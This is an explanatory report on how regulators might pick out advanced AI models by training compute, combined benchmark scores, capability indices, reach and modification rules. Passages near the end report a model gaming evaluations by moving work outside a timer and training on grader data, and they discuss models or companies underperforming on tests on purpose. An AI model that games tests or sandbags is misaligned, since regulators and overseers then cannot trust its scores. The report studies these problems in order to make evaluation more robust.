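Based on the steadier row in the table, a regulator could instead cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. It could update this threshold every three months, say. If the largest run is Grok 4's 5 × 10^26, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would not be covered, although it is above the EU's present threshold. None of the laws in the earlier table works this way.

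Erben and colleagues favour using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and suggest a relative threshold as one way to keep this selection up to date. They would also raise the EU's fixed threshold to 10^26, because they think 10^25 catches older models that probably don't pose systemic risks.

One company can move a relative threshold. If a developer trained one model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise tenfold to 5 × 10^26, and competitors' next models might fall below it even though they were just as capable as before. Regulators could reduce this problem by basing the threshold on the general trend among the largest models, as Erben and colleagues also suggest. They would still need to know how much compute the largest training runs used, which companies often keep secret. Kumar and Manning point out that a relative threshold also makes less sense if the danger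 depends on the absolute scale of training.

### Where compute misjudges a model

Better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. Three years after a model is trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, a developer could match it with 5 × 10^24, and the EU would not presume that the new model has high-impact capabilities. This matters a lot if the regulator wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, but less if it wants to find the leading models. Erben and colleagues note that companies have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models.

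Training after the main run poses a different problem for counting compute, because developers increasingly use reinforcement learning at this stage, rewarding a model for good answers. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave all later training out of the count, partly because it usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. That reason has weakened, since the Chinese company DeepSeek put about 20% of its compute for the reasoning model R1 into later training, according to Erben and colleagues.

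The EU counts this training, but the total may still be a poor measure of capability, because some operations improve a model much more than others. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations might then perform like an unimproved one trained with 4 × 10^25 or more, while its official count would hardly change. Heim and Koessler argue that such improvements also help large models, and so are unlikely to let a small model overtake one with far more pre-training.

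OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, used less pre-training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to an estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at roughly 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If both estimates are right, GPT-5's pre-training alone would not bring it under a law like California's, and whether the law applied would depend on how much compute OpenAI used in later training.

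Models can also perform better by using more compute when they answer. OpenAI's o1, for example, works through a problem at length before it replies. Training-compute thresholds don't count this compute because it is used after training. A model has the same training compute whether it gets a second or an hour to answer, but it may solve problems in an hour that it can't solve in a second.

Distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger one, may be the easiest way to produce a strong model below the threshold. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model in the worked example generates one trillion tokens of private training data for the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating them takes only the forward step, about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 operations in all. The student's total is then about 7.1 × 10^24 if these tokens replace one trillion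 of its original 15 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^24 if they are added to them. Both totals are below the EU's threshold because the 3.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model don't count.

Outsiders often cannot check a model's training compute because developers do not publish their training figures. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models on its list and gives no figure for 8. Where it lacks details of the training, it often estimates compute from test scores. In a trial on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

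### Why regulators still use it

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these faults. They reply that a regulator needs some way to choose which models to examine, and that every better measure of risk is harder to obtain. Nobody can run a capability test on a model that doesn't exist yet, or count its users. Companies can estimate training compute earlier because they plan large runs in advance. The Commission expects providers to make their estimate before the main training run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before that run.

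Checking a model's reported training compute also takes less work than running a full set of capability tests. A regulator can ask for both the parameter-based and the hardware-based estimate and see whether they agree. Cloud companies that rent out the chips could confirm how long a customer used them without seeing the model or its data, although Erben and colleagues say it's unclear whether the AI Act gives officials the power to request this information. Undeclared training runs are much harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but this would also flag honest companies with better algorithms.

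Compute is hard to manipulate in one respect, because cutting it usually makes a model worse if the methods stay the same. By contrast, a developer can make a model do badly on a particular test without making it much less useful. Distillation is a serious exception because it changes the method, and any future technique that falls outside the official definition would be another. Erben and colleagues warn that each new definition gives companies a reason to design around it.

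Another argument for the threshold is that it spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of computing at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, not including staff or earlier experiments. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. For the biggest companies, 10^25 operations is already a small training run. OpenAI had computing equal to about 1.7 million H100s in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and a million H100s running at half speed can perform 10^25 operations in under six hours.

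Lawmakers can protect small companies more directly by adding a revenue test, as the state laws do for their heaviest duties. A discussion draft released in Congress in June 2026 would go further by exempting any developer with revenue of $50 million or less from its frontier rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The drawback of a revenue test is that a small company can still train a dangerous model.

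Some critics object to basing a separate set of rules on compute at all. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche wrote *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) for the think tank CERRE, with support or input from members including Amazon and Microsoft. According to CERRE's summary of the paper, *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, the thresholds risk locking in particular technologies and business models and may not reliably capture the level of risk.

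How much these errors matter depends on what else the law provides. If a harmless model is above the EU's threshold, its provider has some paperwork and can argue for an exemption. If a dangerous model is below the threshold, the Commission can still designate it on other grounds. California's definition includes no other grounds, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model there, however well it scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

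## Scoring a model's capabilities against a reference model

A regulator can use training compute to choose which models to examine, but the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities depends on what a model can do. To apply that definition, someone has to score the new model and a reference model on the same scale and decide how close the two scores must be to count as a match.

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe a method for scoring a model's capabilities against a reference model. The method runs each model on several benchmarks, combines the results into one score, and sets the threshold at the score of a chosen reference model. They wrote the paper as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, so it doesn't represent the Commission's position, and they left open whether officials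 should use the method to classify systemic-risk models.

### Choosing the benchmarks

The benchmarks should test general abilities, and each should cover something the others miss. Hobbhahn and colleagues also want benchmarks that researchers already accept and that are practical to run. As rough guides, they suggest that a benchmark should have more than 100 citations, cost at most $1,000 to run, and take one skilled person at most three days.

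A benchmark also shouldn't be saturated, meaning that the best models all score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Under the proposal, a benchmark is saturated when the top three models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

The table lists the six benchmarks they propose. The last two test agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps.

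| Benchmark | What it tests | Concerns in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects, with ten possible answers per question | Perhaps nearly saturated |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes | Some official answers may be wrong |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest of five levels of maths problems | The four easier levels are probably saturated |
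| HumanEval | Simple programming tasks | Perhaps saturated by May 2025 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks | Fixing real software | All 500 tasks may cost too much |
| MLE-bench, "lite" version | Machine-learning engineering | The full version may cost too much |

### Turning several scores into one

To combine the scores, Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal components analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method for summarising many measurements with a few numbers.

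Suppose researchers give 30 models a maths test and a coding test. They can plot each model as a point, with maths scores on the horizontal axis and coding scores on the vertical. Models that are good at maths are usually good at coding too, so the points form a long, narrow cloud that slopes upward. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line through the cloud along which the points are most spread out. This line is the first principal component, and a model's position along it can replace its two scores with a single score. The second component, at right angles to the first, mostly separates models that are better at coding from those that are better at maths.

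The single number keeps more information when the tests agree more closely. If both tests have the same spread and the correlation between them is 0.8, the first component accounts for 90% of the variance, the usual measure of how much scores differ. If the correlation is zero, it accounts for only 50%, and there is little reason to combine the tests. The same calculation works for four or six benchmarks.

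The regulator needs a table of scores from many models, weak and strong, and then follows these steps:

1. For each benchmark, subtract the average score and divide by the spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate.
2. Find the first principal component, which gives a weight for each benchmark.
3. Multiply a new model's standardised scores by these weights and add them up.
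4. Do the same for the reference model. Its total is the cut-off.

Once the regulator has done this, scoring another model takes only simple arithmetic. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran a trial with 33 models and the first four benchmarks listed above, and got these weights:

| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| MATH, level 5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

A model's total is calculated by multiplying each of its four scores (as a fraction between 0 and 1) by the weight, adding the results and subtracting 5.25.

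The trial used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99, as the reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose it arbitrarily to show how the method works, and wrote that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic choice by July 2025.

The following three models and their scores are invented.

| Invented model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Total | At or above 0.99? |
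|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.27 | Yes |
| B | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.85 | No |
| C | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.58 | Yes |

For model A, the sum is (2.60 × 0.70) + (3.27 × 0.50) + (2.30 × 0.60) + (1.98 × 0.85) − 5.25 = 1.27. Model C is worse than GPT-4o on three of the four benchmarks but gets a higher total than model A because it is very good at maths. A regulator who thinks a match requires similar ability on all four benchmarks would have to add a minimum score for each.

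The proposal includes minimum scores mainly to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The rest are tested on GPQA Diamond and MATH level 5, with minimums of 40% and 45%, and only the models that remain go on to the expensive agent tests. The percentages are illustrative. In the trial data, the first step would have removed 19 of the 33 models, and the first two steps would have kept every model that scored at least as well as GPT-4o.

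### Results of the trial

Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, scored at or above the cut-off. These scores can disagree with the EU's training-compute threshold in either direction. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B was one of the nine, with a score of 1.11, although its training compute is below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52, below the cut-off, although a model of that size passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 4 trillion tokens of training.

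The choice of reference model mattered much more than the statistical method. With OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference, two models would have passed instead of nine. By contrast, a plain average of the four scores puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o. The PCA gave the benchmarks nearly equal weight. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simplified version, with a score from 0 to 1, for a regulator who wants something easier to explain.

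They also tested the ranking's stability by adding random errors of about five percentage points to the scores, or by removing MMLU-Pro. The new ranking agreed closely with the old one (a Kendall's tau of 0.91, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse), so about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed places. They concluded that the method is robust enough for practical use, but called the analysis preliminary.

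Even when the overall ranking is stable, small changes in score can change the classification of models near the threshold. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have passed if it had answered four more of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly.

### Four models from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, includes scores for three other leading models. The table shows three of its benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. The numbers in brackets are each model's difference from Mythos Preview in percentage points.

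| Model | GPQA Diamond | USAMO 2026 | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 94.5 | 97.6 | 77.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3 (−3.2) | 42.3 (−55.3) | 53.4 (−24.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8 (−1.7) | 95.2 (−2.4) | 57.7 (−20.1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 (−0.2) | 74.4 (−23.2) | 54.2 (−23.6) |

Suppose a regulator names Mythos Preview as the reference model and counts any model that scores within five points of it as a match. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, all three other models match it. Only GPT-5.4 matches it on USAMO, which tests maths proofs, and none do on SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.6 would therefore count as a match if the regulator used GPQA Diamond, even though it scores far below Mythos Preview on USAMO.

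Combining the benchmarks still involves this choice, because somebody has to set the weights. In a weighted average of GPQA Diamond and USAMO, Opus 4.6 stays within five points of the reference model only if USAMO has a weight of about 3% or less. With equal weights, it is 29 points behind.

The USAMO result is probably the better guide to the general difference between these two models, because both score close to the maximum on GPQA Diamond. The 3.2-point gap between them on that benchmark is about six questions. But USAMO has only six problems, and neither benchmark tests hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should compare the models on cybersecurity tests.

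### Whether one number is enough

A single score makes sense if models that do well on one kind of task also tend to do well on others, and they largely do. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

However, the first component doesn't explain all the variation in scores. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, it accounted for 69% of the variance and the second component for 18%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a larger and more varied set of benchmarks, and the first component accounted for only about half of the variance. "Claudiness" refers to the second component, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. This component roughly separates models that are good at agent tasks from those that are better at vision and advanced maths. It was only borderline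 significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

The common factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and ran a PCA on each group's scores on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. The first group had only eight models and the second only four, so this is weak evidence.

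Epoch AI's post describes two possible reasons why models improve at many things together. There may be one underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. Or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, but in the second, a developer could build a model that is excellent at hacking or biology and ordinary at everything else, and its general score wouldn't reveal the danger to regulators.

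### The Epoch Capabilities Index

PCA needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues had to estimate a few missing scores, and more go missing over time because researchers rarely run new models on old benchmarks or old models on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need a complete set of scores. It puts models on one scale using scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index.

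The method comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who sat different exams. Suppose model A took tests 1 and 2, and model B took tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 connect them, and with enough such connections a statistician can estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

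C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. For example, the benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should get about 72% on it. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the same model should get 59%.

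Because the scale has no natural zero, Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Other models are included only if at least four of their scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is. Those that qualify get an estimate with a 90% interval.

A regulator could use the index by naming a reference model and taking its ECI as the cut-off. It would then have to decide how to treat models whose intervals include the cut-off. If the cut-off is 150 and a new model's estimate is 148, with an interval from 144 to 152, the model is probably below the cut-off. A cautious regulator would include any model whose interval reaches 150, while one that wanted to avoid burdening companies by mistake would include only models whose whole interval is above 150.

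The index also shows roughly how many models are near the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found that the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other on its original scale. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is about four months of progress. If "most advanced" meant "within four months of the leader", about ten models would have qualified.

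Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what a model can do. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude models did better than expected from their overall capability, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and maths, which partly addresses the problem. A legal cut-off would also depend on which benchmarks a private organisation includes. Google DeepMind funded the original paper, although Epoch AI says it alone controls the index.

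Scores are least certain for the strongest models. Anthropic built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its estimated score has a wide margin of error. Anthropic also found that choosing different but equally reasonable benchmarks could raise or lower that score.

### Rating the tasks as well as the models

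PCA and the ECI both describe a model relative to other models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative that starts with the tasks. The paper later appeared in *Nature*, according to Microsoft's summary of the method, *ADeLe*.

The researchers wrote 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand a task can make. Eleven are for general abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two are for other features that make a question harder, such as its length. Each rubric has levels from 0, for no demand, to "5+". A language model then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings.

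Evaluators run a new model on these questions and see how its success falls as each demand rises. This gives a profile of 18 ability levels that doesn't depend on how other models performed. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example with four abilities. A model with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the task needs level 4 in the second ability and the model only has level 2.

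With such profiles, a regulator could compare a new model with the reference model one ability at a time. It could also set a fixed level without a reference model, for instance by working out which abilities a dangerous task requires, and at what level, and including every model that meets those requirements. The fixed level would keep its meaning even after developers replaced all of today's benchmarks and models.

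Nobody has shown that this method works for classifying dangerous models. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on 63 tasks from ordinary benchmarks, and their rubrics cover general abilities and knowledge. They say regulators could add scales for safety, but somebody would have to write and test them. The first version of the rubrics also groups level 5 and above into one category, which may be too coarse to separate the strongest models.

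### Two other triggers: safety benchmarks and reach

Two companion studies for the Joint Research Centre propose ways to find risky models that a general capability score would miss.

One approach uses safety benchmarks, which test for specific dangerous abilities or behaviour. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that high capability doesn't necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier may still help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Tests written by biologists or security experts could reveal dangers that a test of general reasoning might not. He therefore wants regulators to consider both general capability and safety benchmark results. The benchmarks would cover cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

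Every general-purpose model would first get a cheap capability test and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. To limit the cost, only models that exceeded the capability threshold, or that people meant to use in high-risk areas such as medicine, would get the full safety tests.

This shortcut partly defeats the purpose of the tests, because a model that is weak in general but knows a lot about viruses could fail the capability test and never take the biology test, unless its developer openly built it for such work. A regulator could avoid this by adding a few quick questions on each kind of danger to the first round.

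Vanschoren accepts that safety benchmarks are immature. Those for cybersecurity are fairly good, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Some benchmarks measure whether a model refuses a dangerous request, not whether it could carry it out. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, because someone who downloads the weights may be able to remove the refusals.

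The second trigger is reach. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the number of people who interact directly with a model. The paper's main concern is bias. If a chatbot's answers on climate change or politics are slanted, the effect on one person may be negligible, but with millions of users the slant could change public opinion, even if the model isn't advanced. Röttger and colleagues don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think its harms are almost certainly occurring already.

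Recital 111 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's version, allows thresholds and benchmarks to take account of the number of users a model may affect. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model, includes a presumption that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

Under the proposal, companies that serve more than several thousand users would report every month how many people used each model. The regulator would add up the companies' figures, and a model's reach would count towards systemic risk once it had perhaps millions of users. Röttger and colleagues rejected surveys because most people don't know which version of a model they are using, and rejected download counts because they don't measure use.

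The totals would still be rough, because one person may use the same model through two companies, and one business may pass a model on to thousands of customers. The study leaves open whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. Some duties for systemic-risk models, such as protecting the weights from theft, would do little about bias, but Röttger and colleagues think most are general enough to help. Since the totals would be rough and the harms are probably less severe than those of the most capable models, reach seems more useful as an additional consideration than as a reason on its own to put a model in the upper class.

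### Errors in the scores

The same model can get different scores on the same test. For example, the evaluation project MathArena scored Opus 4.6 at 47.0% on USAMO 2026, while Anthropic scored it at 42.3% following MathArena's grading method. Mythos Preview's results on one set of software tasks ranged from 56.4% to 61.4% across attempts. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel et al., 2026), an analysis of more than 4,000 models, warns that public leaderboards are so noisy that it is unclear when a higher rank reflects greater ability.

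Scores can also be too high because a model cheats. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to make code run faster and moved the work to a part of the program that the timer didn't cover. In another, it found the data that the grader would use and trained a forecasting model on it. Anthropic discarded these runs after checking the records, but a regulator that received only the final scores couldn't detect the cheating.

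Hobbhahn and colleagues would reduce random error by prescribing exactly how to run each benchmark and averaging three runs for most of the question-and-answer tests. Averaging reduces the effect of a model's inconsistency between attempts, but it can't make up for a small number of questions. Anthropic ran each USAMO problem ten times, but there were only six problems, and Opus 4.6 might have scored higher on a different six. A regulator should therefore treat a model just below the line as undecided and test it further.

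### Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

The proposed rule for retiring saturated benchmarks may be too lenient. GPQA Diamond hardly separates the four models in the 2026 example, but it would stay in use because none of them is within one point of 100%. Krakauer treats a benchmark as saturated above 90%, and all four models score higher than that. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator assume a lower ceiling if some questions have wrong answers, but even a ceiling of 95% wouldn't be low enough to retire GPQA Diamond, since the third-best score is 92.8%.

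Saturation can also distort the weights. PCA divides each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation, so a percentage point counts for more when the scores are close together. Among the four models from 2026, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 26 on USAMO. If a regulator standardised the scores using only these models and gave the two benchmarks equal weight, one point on GPQA Diamond would count about 17 times as much as one on USAMO. A couple of lucky guesses on GPQA Diamond could then outweigh a real difference in mathematical ability. Including weaker models in the table reduces this problem.

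The proposal's six-monthly updates would allow harder benchmarks to replace saturated ones, but Anthropic's experience with its own index suggests that too few benchmarks are hard enough for the best models. New benchmarks are also difficult to calibrate. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones because hardly any model has done well on them yet.

A different problem is contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data, so the model may remember an answer instead of working it out. Anthropic checked questions and answers from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, and found most of them in its training data. To see whether this had raised scores, its staff rewrote 100 questions so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview and two rival models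 did better on the new versions, so memory probably wasn't the main reason for their original scores.

This check doesn't work for every benchmark. Anthropic also found many images from MMMU-Pro, which uses material from exams and textbooks, but it couldn't easily write equivalent questions and left the benchmark out of the system card. A company could not leave out a benchmark that the law required.

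Evaluators can avoid most contamination by using new or secret questions. The 2026 olympiad took place after Anthropic had finished collecting training data for Mythos Preview, and the questions in the classified US tests are secret. Zhou and colleagues also rate how unusual each question is, which helps identify questions a model may have memorised. Companies can't use secret questions to classify their own models, so Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer public benchmarks where providers assess themselves, with hidden test sets as a check.

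### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools or further training. If they do too little, a strong model looks weak. In the trial with 33 models, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came third from last, below several small models from 2023 and 2024. It kept reaching its text limit before submitting an answer. With that result, it would have failed the first step of the proposed procedure and received no further testing.

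Access to tools can change models' scores and the differences between them. Without tools, Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 by 24.6 points on CharXiv. When both can run Python code to analyse the images, the lead falls to 14.3 points.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would give every model in the agent tests the same basic tools for running commands, writing code and editing files. The comparison needs only the relative differences between models, so they don't aim for the best possible performance. This is reasonable if weak elicitation lowers every score by a similar amount. The R1 and CharXiv results suggest that it often doesn't, so testers should also check why a model failed, at least when its score is surprisingly low.

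A company may want a low score, since that would keep its model out of the upper class. It could make the model worse at the tests or put little effort into testing it. Hobbhahn and colleagues have several answers to this:

- A low score is bad publicity, because customers use the same benchmarks to choose models.
- The rules should forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. Statistical checks and whistleblowers could reveal violations.
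- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods that the company says it used, the regulator's result should count.

Bad publicity is the weakest of these deterrents, because a company can advertise its results on other benchmarks, and a model near the threshold needs to lose only a point or two to fall below it. The regulator's own tests would be a stronger deterrent, but they require early access to the model and staff who are about as good at elicitation as the developer's.

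A model might also do badly on purpose without its developer's knowledge, as Anthropic considers in the system card for Mythos Preview. Bad publicity and a ban on training on the test questions wouldn't prevent this, since both influence the developer rather than the model. Repeated tests with different prompts and tools might reveal it, but only if the model did better in some of them.

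## New versions and modified models

A capability score applies to one version of a model, but developers keep changing their models after testing them. They train the models further, compress them to run on cheaper chips and give them new tools, while other companies adapt copies for their own customers. After each change, a regulator has to decide whether the modified model stays in the original's class. The developer also has to know whether it can rely on the original's safety assessment or must do a new one, since a new version can need new tests even if its class stays the same.

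### Changes by the original developer

In the EU, a new version from the same developer usually counts as the same model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes anything the provider later does to the model, whether before or after release. A model classified as posing systemic risk therefore keeps that classification through any number of updates, and its provider must keep the documentation current and continue assessing the risks.

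The Commission treats versions built on one pre-training run as one model, even if the company names them "version 4" and "version 5". If version 5 comes from a new pre-training run, it appears to need its own classification, even if customers can hardly tell it from version 4.

A model can also enter the upper class long after release, because the provider's later training counts towards the 10^25 threshold. Under the guidelines, providers below the threshold should therefore keep tracking their compute throughout the model's life.

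Under a stricter rule in the Commission's 2025 draft, a provider's changes to its own model would have produced a new model if they used more than a third of the original training compute, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final guidelines apply this threshold only to changes made by other companies.

### The one-third rule

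A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since this is hard to judge, the European Commission uses a rough test and counts a change as significant if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines describes such cases as exceptional.

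The 400-billion-parameter model needed 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold of one third of that compute is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. By the usual formula for training compute, another company would reach the threshold by training all the model's parameters on 5 trillion more tokens. The computing would cost about $8 million at 2024 prices. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens of legal documents would use only 2.4 × 10^21 operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

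Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a modifier that trains every parameter reaches a third of the original compute at a third of the original tokens, whatever the model's size. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly for this reason. Under a fixed threshold, a company could train a small model on far more additional data than a large one before becoming a provider.

Modifiers often don't know the original figure, because many developers keep it secret. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. The threshold is 10^25 for systemic-risk models and 10^23 for other general-purpose models, so the substitute figures are about 3.3 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^22.

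This fallback is usually stricter than the main rule. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 operations to the example model is below the main rule's line if it knows the original figure, but above the fallback's line if it doesn't. The difference is much larger for the 70-billion-parameter model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 operations, where the line falls from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22. A developer that keeps its figure secret can therefore create duties for the companies that build on its model. However, anyone who knows the number of parameters and can guess the amount of training data can usually estimate the figure.

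When a modification to a systemic-risk model crosses the threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the risk-management duties. For other general-purpose models, the modifier's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification and the data it added.

If the modification is below the threshold, the original provider apparently remains responsible for the modified model, even if it did not take part in the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers this from the guidelines and notes an exception for a company that markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. The exception could matter a lot because companies often sell adapted models under their own brands.

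The rule may also leave nobody clearly responsible for reporting a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights, and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total, 1.1 × 10^25, exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. But the second company added less than a third of the original compute, so the rough test doesn't make it a provider, and the original developer didn't do the extra training. The Commission could still designate the model if it learned of the model and found its capabilities or impact great enough.

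The main problem with the rule is that compute is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Training a model to stop refusing requests for help with weapons could take thousands of times less compute than the rule's threshold, yet the change might be more dangerous than training on 5 trillion tokens of ordinary web pages.

The Commission allows for such cases by calling the test indicative and promising to look at each case individually. It also accepts that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, and expects the number to grow as companies use more compute for them. It chose the fraction because it expected that much training to change a model significantly, but the guidelines cite no experiments to support this expectation.

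### Measuring the change in behaviour

The alternative is to measure how differently the modified model behaves. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this and treats behaviour as one consideration among several. Outside experts wrote the study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

Some changes, such as moving a model to different chips that produce identical outputs, don't affect its behaviour. Better prompts and new tools may improve a model's results, but the researchers count these as changes to the system around the model.

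Their preferred measure uses capability profiles. Testers estimate the level of both models in four broad areas of thinking and add up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. Mathematicians call the total the L1 distance:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Suppose the original model's levels are 3.0, 3.5, 2.5 and 4.0, and the modified model's are 3.4, 3.5, 2.3 and 4.1. The distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. A regulator could instead use the L∞ distance, which is the largest single difference, here 0.4. That would reveal a big jump in one area but give no weight to smaller changes in the others.

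The second measure compares the models' answers to individual questions. Two models may both get 80% on a multiple-choice test but make different mistakes. A measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA) shows how much more they agree than two unrelated models with the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would. Suppose each question has four options. Two unrelated models that are each right 80% of the time would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. They would choose the same wrong answer on another 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two models give the same answer to 90% of the questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.71. The full version uses the probability that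 each model assigns to every option, which gives more information than the final answers.

The two measures can give different results. A modified model may have the same profile as the original but answer many individual questions differently. It may also give the same answers up to a certain difficulty but do much better on the hardest questions, which could change its profile a lot even though most of its answers stayed the same.

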